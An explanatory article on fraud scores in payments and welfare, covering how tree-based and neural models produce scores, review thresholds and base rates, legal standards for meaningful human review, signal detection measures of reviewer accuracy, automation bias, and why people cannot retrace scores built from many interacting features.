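# Can human reviewers check a fraud score built from hundreds of features?

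## How a fraud score is made and what the reviewer sees

A fraud score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a payment, an application or a person, and it should rise with the probability of fraud. Banks score card payments, online shops score orders, and some welfare agencies score people who receive benefits. Many organisations send some of the scored cases to a human reviewer, who examines and decides each case before the decision takes effect, and they name this reviewer as the safeguard against the model's mistakes. How well the safeguard works depends on what the reviewer can check, which in turn depends on how the score is made and how much of that the reviewer sees.

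### From past cases to a score

Fraud teams used to rely on rules written by people, such as holding every large order that ships abroad. Virtually no fraud team used machine learning until the early 2010s, according to O'Reilly's *Machine Learning and Fraud Modeling*, a chapter from a handbook on fraud prevention. One early exception was Fraud Sciences, which PayPal bought in 2008. Its analysts inspected every fraud case sent for manual investigation and suggested things a model could measure, or at least gave the main reasons for their decision, which the company turned into inputs for the model. An analyst there would presumably have recognised many of those inputs as their own ideas.

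The inputs to a fraud score are usually called features. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank whose card-payment model has 87 of them. Some are facts about the payment, such as its amount, currency and merchant type. Others measure how far the payment is from the cardholder's home region, or whether the device matches one the bank has on record. The rest count the payments and total the spending over the past hour, day and week, and compare both with what is normal for that cardholder.

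Many current models use far more features. Stripe, a payment company that scores payments for the businesses that use it, cites "hundreds of risk factors" in its documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*. One of its engineers, Ryan Drapeau, put the number at more than 1,000 characteristics per payment in Stripe's 2023 article *How we built it*. Most of Stripe's features are aggregates over its whole network of businesses, as ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* explains, so a shop's own analyst could not look them up. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), by contrast, reports on a card fraud model with only 14 features.

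Developers train a fraud model on past cases labeled fraudulent or legitimate. For card payments, they get these labels with little extra work because cardholders dispute charges they did not make, but the labels arrive late. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which trained a payment model on more than 100 features and retrained it every month, kept a lag of two cycles so that the labels could mature.

Many fraud models are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes/no questions, each about one feature, such as whether the account is less than a week old or whether the amount is above $300. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to an endpoint, or leaf, which has a value. In the simplest kind of tree, that value is the share of past cases at the leaf that were fraudulent. The training program chooses the questions by trying many ways of splitting the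 past cases, keeping the split that best separates fraudulent from legitimate ones, and then repeating the search inside each branch.

A single tree is crude, so developers combine hundreds. In a random forest, each tree grows from a different random sample of past cases, and the score is the average of their outputs. In gradient boosting, the other common method, trees are built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score comes from the sum of their values. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) used boosting with 300 trees, each at most six questions deep. Its developers did not specify which features belong together, because the later questions in a tree already depend on the answers to earlier ones. A long distance between billing and shipping address can therefore raise the score of a new account without changing the score of a ten-year-old account.

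Stripe dropped the tree-based part of its model in mid-2022 and moved to a deep neural network alone. Drapeau wrote that all such models are black boxes to some extent, and neural networks more so than other types.

### Thresholds and the base rate

The organisation sets thresholds to decide what happens at each score. Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments scoring 75 or higher and allows those scoring 65 to 74, though businesses on some plans can look at these in a review queue.

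Any threshold produces some false positives (legitimate cases treated as fraud) and false negatives (fraudulent cases treated as legitimate). A lower threshold for blocking catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. The balance between fraud caught and honest customers blocked depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are fraudulent. In payments, that share is tiny. At the European bank it is about 0.08%, or roughly 3,400 of 4.2 million payments a day.

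According to Stripe's own figures, reported by Drapeau, roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then contain about 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate payments, and Stripe would wrongly block about 999 of the legitimate ones. Even if Stripe caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

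The rarity of fraud also affects how to read the score. A model that treated every past case alike could do well in training by labeling nearly everything legitimate, so developers often give fraudulent cases extra weight. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* set that weight to the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent cases. At one fraud in 1,000 cases, each fraud counts about a thousand times as much as a legitimate case. Such weighting raises scores. Unless someone has converted the score back into a probability, a reviewer who reads 60 out of 100 as a 60% chance of fraud will overestimate the risk.

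### One payment at one merchant

The best-documented review process is at a large online merchant that the researchers do not name. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024), the merchant's fraud analysts reviewed 500 past transactions in each of seven set-ups, which differed in what the screen showed. The study's dataset holds 231,362 transactions from autumn 2019. The model is a random forest. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study at the same merchant, reports that it has 111 features.

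Suppose that a customer orders a $400 phone from a new account and has it sent to an address other than the card's billing address. The model gives the order a score between 0 and 1000. Below 500 the merchant would approve it automatically, as it does with 82.1% of transactions. Above 617 it would refuse it automatically, which happens to 3.2%. This order scores 560 and so falls into the review band, the range of scores that the merchant leaves to its analysts. The two automatic outcomes leave 14.7% of transactions for people to decide, or about 34,000 over the eight weeks. (The merchant also has some rules of its own that send transactions from outside the band to review. These account for 6.2% of the dataset.)

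About 15% of the transactions that the analysts review are fraudulent. That is much higher than the average for online retail, which merchants in Visa's worldwide survey, the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), put at 3.5% of orders. It is also much lower than a score of 560 out of 1000 might suggest. An analyst who approved every transaction without looking would be right 85% of the time.

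The analyst's screen shows the score next to the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the customer's internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. In the last stage of both studies, the analysts also saw an explanation of the score, usually a list of the six features that had affected it most. Features that suggested fraud were shown in red, and those that suggested the opposite were in green.

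The analyst can approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may research it further or ask the customer whether they made the purchase. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes time and money, so the merchant cannot use it for every order.

The other two choices carry different risks. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the merchant refunds the card's real owner, loses the phone and pays a surcharge to the card processor. The merchant may also attract more fraudsters and, if fraud becomes frequent, face penalties. If the analyst declines a legitimate order, the merchant may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. In a formula by Amarasinghe and colleagues, approving a fraudulent order worth *v* dollars costs α*v*, and declining a legitimate one costs (β + δλ)*v*. Here β is the probability of losing the sale, δ is the probability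 of losing the customer in the longer term, and λ is the customer's future value as a multiple of the present order.

It follows that, for an order with probability *p* of being fraudulent, declining is cheaper than approving when

*p* > (β + δλ) / (α + β + δλ).

The probability of fraud at which an analyst should decline an order does not depend on the order's value, because the value cancels out. If an approved fraud cost three times as much as a wrongly declined order, the analyst should decline at a probability of 25% or higher. Whether the analyst made the right choice therefore depends on the probability at the time, not on whether the order later turns out to be fraudulent.

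Reviewers decide quickly. In the study by Jesus and colleagues, where analysts could only approve or decline, they averaged between 43 and 60 seconds per case, depending on what the screen showed. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed escalation, added extra time for it, and reported averages between 51 and 79 seconds. Both studies used the same three professional analysts, so the figures are a guide to how this merchant works rather than an industry average.

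Manual review of this sort is still common but becoming less so. Merchants in Visa's survey screen 21% of their orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and decline 18% of the orders they review. Reviewers don't always see the score the model produced. Stripe deliberately changes the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

### When the score opens an investigation

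In welfare, the score often rates a person rather than a payment, and a high score starts an inquiry. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, which has about 30,000 welfare recipients, used such a model from 2017 until it put the system on hold in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data. It found 315 inputs, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance. The model combines 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions, into a score between 0 and 1.

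Officials ranked every recipient by score and referred people in the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 in an average year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random.

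The investigator who handles a high score in Rotterdam has a different job from the merchant's analyst. The analyst has a minute to judge a specific order, and if a fraudulent one slips through, the cardholder will probably complain. The investigator has much more time and can ask for documents that the model never had, but will get no such complaint later. The truth may emerge after months of inquiry, and it may never emerge for people whom nobody investigates. The right answer is also less clear, because Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

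The consequences also begin before investigators reach a finding. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, published the story of Imane, a Rotterdam woman with chronic back pain. The city's fraud investigators first questioned her in 2019. She lost her benefits for a month, borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to take a job. Two years later she was under suspicion again.

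Other agencies are now trying similar models. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing one that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The department says its staff will make all decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023 and how many of those referrals proved justified. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

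According to both statements, a person reviews the score before it has consequences. How much this protects a claimant, or a customer with a new account who is buying a $400 phone, depends on whether the reviewer can tell when the score is wrong and whether the errors a reviewer could catch are the ones the organisation credits the reviewer with catching.

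## What it means to check a score

The analyst at the large merchant has the order for a $400 phone and its score of 560 on the screen. The analyst could do at least four things that people would call checking the score, and each can expose a different kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of checking

The analyst could retrace how the model reached the score. For this merchant's random forest, that would mean taking the order's 111 features through every tree, noting the value at each leaf the order reaches, and averaging those values. This would expose a fault in the software that runs the model, but not much else. If the database has the wrong age for the account, for example, retracing the calculation correctly would produce the same wrong score.

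A more practical check is to compare the model's inputs with another record of the same facts. The Dutch data protection authority gives an example in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its consultation document for organisations that use algorithms to decide about people. A misplaced comma turns an ordinary amount into a huge one, and the algorithm treats it as a sign of fraud. A person would quickly recognise the typing error. This check works only for inputs that the reviewer can see and compare with something, and it doesn't show whether the model draws sensible conclusions from correct facts.

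The analyst could also judge the order independently, deciding from the evidence whether it looks fraudulent before comparing that answer with the score. The sequence matters because people tend to hold on to whatever they see first. AP suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm gives any output, a technique known as cognitive forcing. The merchant's screen, however, shows the score next to the evidence.

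When an independent judgment and a score disagree, either may be wrong. The philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) point out in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that users often cannot verify an output themselves and so depend on the system for what they know. They propose giving users "defeaters", information that the system is unreliable in the particular case.

Finally, the reviewer could ask whether the score looks plausible. This takes seconds, and with about a minute per case, many reviewers probably do this. But they are comparing the score only with their own idea of what fraud looks like, so they will pass a wrong score that fits this idea and may doubt a correct one that depends on something they cannot see, such as payments the same device made at other shops that morning.

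A reviewer who approves a score without looking hasn't checked it, but this can be hard to tell from the records. If 95% of a system's recommendations are right, a careful reviewer will accept nearly as many as someone who clicks "approve" every time. The legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), use "warm bodies" for people whose presence in an automated process is only symbolic.

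Appeals begin after the decision, when the affected person contests it. That person may bring facts that neither the model nor the reviewer had. But appeals reach only errors that harm someone who notices and complains, so they miss orders that the merchant wrongly approved for a thief.

Audits look at the whole model rather than one case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where someone examines combined data from many cases and may have the model retrained. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, and could do it very well for years without noticing a slow decline in the model's accuracy. A developer doing systemic oversight would watch for that decline over thousands of patients.

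### A wrong score and a wrong outcome

Suppose the merchant has converted its scores into probabilities, and the phone order's score converts to a 60% chance of fraud. The analyst declines the order, and the customer turns out to be honest. The merchant was wrong about this customer, but the score may have been right, because a 60% chance of fraud means that about 40% of such orders are honest.

A fraud score is wrong if correct inputs and a sound model would have given a different one, while an outcome is wrong if the decision turns out to be mistaken for that person. If the model is sound, about 60 of every 100 orders with a 60% score will be fraudulent and about 40 will be legitimate. Declining all 100 would produce about 40 wrong outcomes even though the scores were right. A complaint from one honest customer with a 60% score is therefore no evidence of a model error. To find out whether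 the 60% is accurate, the merchant has to check how many of the orders with that score were fraudulent.

A wrong score can also lead to the right decision. If the database lists a fraudster's ten-year-old account as two days old, the score may be far too high, and the analyst will decline a fraudulent order partly because of a false record. Nobody complains, so the error stays in the database until it affects an honest customer.

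Some cases are harder to classify. AP describes a person whose address field is empty because the authorities keep the address secret to protect the person. All the records are correct, and for most people a missing address may well be a warning sign. A reviewer who knows why the field is empty has outside information (facts the model did not have) and can prevent a wrong outcome without finding an error in the calculation. Whether the score itself was wrong depends on whether a sound model would have had a feature for protected addresses.

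The distinction matters when an organisation cites overrides as proof that its reviewers catch the model's errors. Many of those overrides may involve cases like the protected address or an honest customer who happened to answer the phone. These corrections are valuable, but they are weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a wrong score.

### "Meaningful" as a legal term

Most of the law on human review depends on whether the review is "meaningful". Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so organisations have a reason to show that their human reviews are meaningful.

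Under EU guidelines from 2018, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish regulator AEPD, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies the computer's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. AEPD adds that reviewers need independence and enough time. Someone overseeing decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read 21 pages a minute.

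In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that only produce scores. The court held that generating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in another company's decision. Having an employee at the other company formally sign off each case may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22. The European Commission proposed weakening the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law, but according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states has dropped the proposal.

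In the UK's version of the GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. These safeguards include the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. They apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The new articles, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, do not define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also make regulations declaring that the human involvement in certain kinds of cases is or is not meaningful.

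The UK regulator lists five criteria in its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

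The criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The regulator gives freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a significant decision. It also acknowledges that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to fully explain or challenge the result. In a draft impact assessment two months later, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

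AP covers similar topics but focuses more on whether reviewers use the authority they formally have. Its main example is Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. The staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, including data corrections. Employees feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overruled the algorithm.

The ICO's five criteria are sensible, since a reviewer who lacks authority, training or time will not catch many errors. But a reviewer can meet all five and still be bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because none of them requires a reviewer's changes to be correct. The Dutch document comes closer to testing this, since it recommends deliberately giving reviewers misleading outputs to see whether they object.

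Some researchers start from results instead. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They think an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The merchant's analyst can approve or decline any order in the review band and presumably wants to decide well, but it is doubtful that the analyst knows enough. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and warn that overseers can introduce their own errors.

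### Measuring whether review catches errors

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for measuring how well people make yes/no decisions from uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for human oversight. The "signal" is a wrong recommendation, meaning one that would lead to a wrong outcome if followed. The reviewer's task is to object to wrong recommendations and leave right ones alone.

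Two numbers describe the reviewer's record. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Neither is of much use alone. For example, a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would have a hit rate of 100%. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) makes the same point with a memory test. If researchers show someone only faces from an earlier list and ask whether each was on it, someone who remembers none of them can get a perfect score by always answering yes.

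The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a certain threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and one can calculate it from the two rates:

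*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread. A *d′* of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The measure of the threshold is *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, which is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to object and negative for one who objects readily.

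Unlike a simple accuracy figure, *d′* measures a reviewer's ability separately from their willingness to object. Wixted compares someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% with someone whose rates are 98% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, they would get 84% and 74% of the answers right. Yet both have a *d′* of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they say yes.

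Suppose a fraud system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5.

| | Reviewer overturns | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Across 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly overrides 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. This happens even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor incompetent, and finds most of the errors and accepts nine out of ten correct recommendations. Correct recommendations are so common that about three out of four overrides are mistakes.

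This reviewer could easily meet the legal criteria, with full authority, good training and access to all the data. Overturning 125 of 1,000 recommendations is strong evidence of real influence. A reviewer who approved every recommendation without looking would fail the legal test and catch no errors, but the system would still be right 95% of the time.

In general, if a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, review improves accuracy only if

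*F* < *H* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, the reviewer has to wrongly reject fewer than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations to fix more errors than they introduce. Even a reviewer who caught every error would need to keep that rate below 5.3%.

The reviewer could do better by objecting less often. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how well the person can detect it and how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious, this reviewer should object only when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. Because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, that takes evidence more than 19 times as common among wrong recommendations as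 among right ones. The reviewer would then object to about 12% of wrong recommendations and 0.4% of right ones. Per 1,000 recommendations, this would fix six errors, introduce three or four and raise accuracy from 95% to about 95.3%. That is the highest accuracy possible for a reviewer with this ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and the improvement may not be worth the reviewer's salary.

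The limit on the false-alarm rate depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much damage as overturning a right one, the limit rises from 3.2% to about 16%, and the reviewer in the table becomes worth having. If overturning a right recommendation does more damage, the limit falls below 3.2%. The merchant loses the phone if the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation to approve, and loses a sale if the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation to decline, so it makes sense to calculate the two rates separately for each kind of recommendation.

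The limit also depends on which cases the reviewer gets. About 15% of the transactions that the merchant's analysts review are fraudulent, so if the system recommended approving all of them, 15% of its recommendations would be wrong. At a hit rate of 60%, the limit would then be about 10.6%, and the reviewer from the example would improve accuracy slightly, from 85% to 85.5%. This is why it is sensible to send people only the uncertain cases, though nobody would then catch the system's errors in the other cases.

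Real reviewers often have a third option, which is to escalate an unclear case. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) proposes recording whether the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or escalates the case. Escalated cases need a final decision before they can count towards either rate. Lonkar adds that having a human checkpoint is not enough evidence of safety.

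No reviewer can reach a hit rate of 100% if some wrong outcomes are unforeseeable. Some orders with a correct score of 60% may come from honest customers whom nothing on the screen distinguishes from thieves. A low hit rate may therefore result from limited evidence rather than poor reviewing.

### Automation bias

People often attribute a low hit rate to automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EU's AI Act describes it as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says it is the only psychological bias the act names.

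In signal detection terms, automation bias is a hit rate lower than the available evidence would justify. It can arise in two ways. The reviewer may see the evidence but set the threshold for objecting too high, perhaps because the computer seems authoritative or because overrides lead to awkward questions. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then both fall, while discrimination stays the same. Or the reviewer may stop looking for evidence, which lowers discrimination. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition of this second kind, in which the output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Telling reviewers to object more often might help if the threshold is too high, but a reviewer who has stopped looking would only make more random objections.

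A low hit rate does not prove automation bias. In the example above, the reviewer with the best possible threshold lets 44 of the 50 errors through. This is the right policy for someone with that ability if errors are rare and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. To show automation bias, a study would have to show that the reviewer had usable evidence and gave it too little weight. A natural test is to compare the same reviewer's judgments of similar cases with and without the recommendation.

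High accuracy does not rule out bias either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that gives recommendations with AI that works from hypotheses, and shows that people can be equally accurate with both yet need different amounts of evidence to decide. Experts in the subject showed this shift too.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a problem with proving automation bias in court, because for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what the unbiased, true outcome would have been. Without that outcome, nobody can tell which recommendations were wrong. For example, if a Rotterdam welfare investigator never learns what happened to the people the model did not select, nobody can calculate a hit rate for them.

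The opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion. AP describes it as underestimating an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate, and notes that it often arises in decisions about people, such as granting a visa or a loan. Reviewers with this tendency override too many correct recommendations. Training that warns reviewers only about automation bias could make them more prone to algorithm aversion, and in the example above, false alarms did more damage than missed errors.

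### Reasons for review other than catching errors

There are good reasons to involve a person even if accuracy doesn't improve. AP connects human review with dignity. It describes how a civil servant with a background in social work might once have visited a family at home to assess its finances, whereas both sides now have to rely on an online form. Someone who faces losing benefits may reasonably want to explain the situation to a person who can understand it and has the power to act on it.

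A hearing can correct some wrong outcomes by bringing out new facts, but how many it corrects depends on whether the reviewer believes the right people. An official who is easily fooled, or who distrusts everyone, can give each claimant a polite and patient hearing and still correct few errors. Many reviewers never speak to the person. The merchant's analysts, for example, contact customers only if they escalate the order.

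Individual justice, which means taking account of a person's particular circumstances, comes closest to a control on errors. A model works with general patterns, while a reviewer can consider things that no feature covers. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better at judging unusual cases and taking ethics into account. But a reviewer with more freedom also has more chances to change a correct recommendation to a wrong one. AP warns that reviewers may have biases that an algorithm lacks, and that employers may influence them. In one example, an insurance claims intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

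Responsibility is perhaps the most common reason for having a person check a score. If a bank freezes an account by mistake, many people feel that a human being should answer for it. But the person who answers for a mistake may not have been able to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues argue that real responsibility requires sufficient knowledge of the situation and control over it. On that view, a reviewer who could not have recognised the error is not fully responsible for it, even if the organisation's documents name them as the decision-maker.

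## Why a person cannot retrace a score built from hundreds of features

Retracing a score through every tree is simple but slow. With 500 trees of up to nine questions each, one person's score in Rotterdam's welfare model could depend on as many as 4,500 questions. At two seconds per question, an investigator would need up to two and a half hours, and would only reproduce the score the model had already given.

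The web page *rotterdam risk scores* runs the city's real model and prints the conditions that a person's data met in the model's trees. In one tree, a hypothetical recipient got a value of 0.0066 after meeting these among other conditions: they had a first child before the age of 17.5, had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days, and had fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". For one complete profile, the page prints well over a hundred conditions before the risk score of 0.6661, including more than 170.5 words written by a social worker and more than 25.5 outgoing phone calls. The list doesn't show which conditions mattered most, or which mattered only because another was also met.

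A reviewer might therefore settle for following the calculation well enough to say which facts moved the score and why, but this is also harder than it sounds.

### Features that depend on each other

In tree-based models, the effect of one feature on the score usually depends on other features. If each feature instead added a fixed amount, a reviewer could look up the largest amounts in a table and ignore the rest.

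Suppose an online shop trains one small decision tree on 20,000 past orders. The tree sorts orders by whether the account is less than a week old and whether the order is worth more than $300.

| | $300 or less | More than $300 |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 200 frauds in 1,000 orders (20%) | 80 frauds in 1,000 orders (8%) |
| Older account | 160 frauds in 16,000 orders (1%) | 120 frauds in 2,000 orders (6%) |

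This pattern could have a good reason. Thieves with a list of stolen card numbers may open new accounts and buy something cheap to find out which cards still work, while a thief who has broken into an old account may buy something expensive right away.

Fraud occurs in 6.7% of large orders and 2.1% of small ones, so an analyst who finds a $400 phone suspicious is right on average. The price raises the score from 1.6% (the average for older accounts) to 6% if the account is ten years old, but lowers it from 14% to 8% if the account is new. An analyst who concludes that a new account and a high price both raised the score would be wrong about the price.

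A third question can reverse the effect again. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 large orders from new accounts went to an address other than the billing address, and 60 of these were fraudulent, compared with 20 of the other 800. Suppose also that the address makes no difference for small orders. For a new account, a high price now raises the score from 20% to 30% if the addresses differ, and lowers it from 20% to 2.5% if they match. A reviewer who thinks an order looks suspicious may be right, but can't tell from that how the model used the facts.

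Three features form three pairs and one triple, while 300 features form 44,850 pairs (300 × 299 / 2) and about 4.5 million triples (300 × 299 × 298 / 6). These counts are upper limits, since no real model uses every combination. A tree with nine questions contains at most 36 pairs, so Rotterdam's 500 trees could involve at most 18,000 of the 49,455 pairs that 315 features can form. But a reviewer does not know in advance which pairs those are, and 18,000 is still too many to keep track of.

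The reversal in the invented tree can also happen in real ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that men and women in Rotterdam's model went down different branches with different questions, so being male may have raised the score for some people and lowered it for others. Some interactions are weak, though. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues compared average scores for different combinations of gender and parenthood in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Being a woman added 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without. A reviewer who ignored that interaction would misjudge the score only slightly, but finding this out required access to the model and a planned experiment.

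A computer can partly retrace a score by changing one feature and scoring the person again. The Pulitzer Center's article starts with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranks 16,815th among Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients. Higher numbers mean higher risk, and investigations start at about 27,000. Changing him to a woman moves him 4,542 places closer to an investigation. Two children add another 2,134 places, the end of a long relationship 3,267 and trouble paying bills 1,959. These amounts apply only to this man and this order of changes, and someone else might move by quite different amounts. Braun and colleagues had the model, its code and its training data, but still could not test every combination of the 315 features. They tested each feature separately and then built a few profiles from the results.

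### Four variables at a time

*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes a study in which the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many interacting variables a person can handle. Thirty academics looked at bar graphs and completed sentences about how the variables in them affected each other. A simple problem might be about how much more people like fresh cakes than frozen ones, and whether that difference is larger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In harder problems, further variables affected how much that difference changed.

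In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants' accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables they did no better than chance. The study therefore puts the limit at about four. The participants had experience with this kind of data and could look at the graphs, so forgetting the numbers is unlikely to explain the result. The study was small, and its problems forced people to consider all the variables together, but so does following a path through a deep tree in which the meaning of each answer depends on the others.

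Research on working memory gives similar numbers. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a long dispute over whether the figure is closer to seven, which depends partly on what counts as an item. A reviewer who faces a model with 111 features has far more to keep track of than either estimate allows.

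People get around these limits by dividing a problem into parts, or by treating several variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time, though a driver reads it from a dial as a single quantity. This saves the driver effort, but the driver can't tell from the dial how the speed depends on distance or time. An experienced fraud analyst may likewise see a new account, an unfamiliar device and express delivery as one pattern, "stolen card". This probably helps the analyst judge the order, but the analyst can't tell from the pattern what the score would have been if the account had been a year old.

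### Weighing many cues

People are poor at combining features even when the features don't interact. The evidence comes from studies comparing "clinical" prediction, where an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, with "statistical" prediction, where a formula combines them. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in 1954. In 1979, Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which the experts had done better than the formula when both used the same inputs.

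One of Dawes's examples is graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Giving all three inputs equal weight worked even better, at 0.48. (The committee's figure is the least certain, because it rests on only 23 students.)

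Part of the experts' problem is that the weight they give each fact shifts with the context and with irrelevant details. Researchers have fitted formulas to individual experts' past judgments to approximate how each expert usually weighs the facts. These formulas apply the same weights every time, and they tend to predict better than the experts they are based on. This was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who judged from a personality test whether patients had a neurosis or a psychosis.

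In one study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly, a possible exception to the pattern of such formulas beating the people they are fitted to. But when another researcher rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, most of the formulas were more accurate than their officers.

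An analyst who tries to reproduce a fraud model's calculation in their head has a harder task than the loan officers. The officers only had to apply their own weights to five inputs, whereas the analyst would have to apply the model's weights, which nobody has shown them, to a hundred or more.

Dawes thought that people were good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the details they had recorded did predict survival. The comparisons between people and formulas also gave both the same facts, so they do not cover a reviewer who has outside information.

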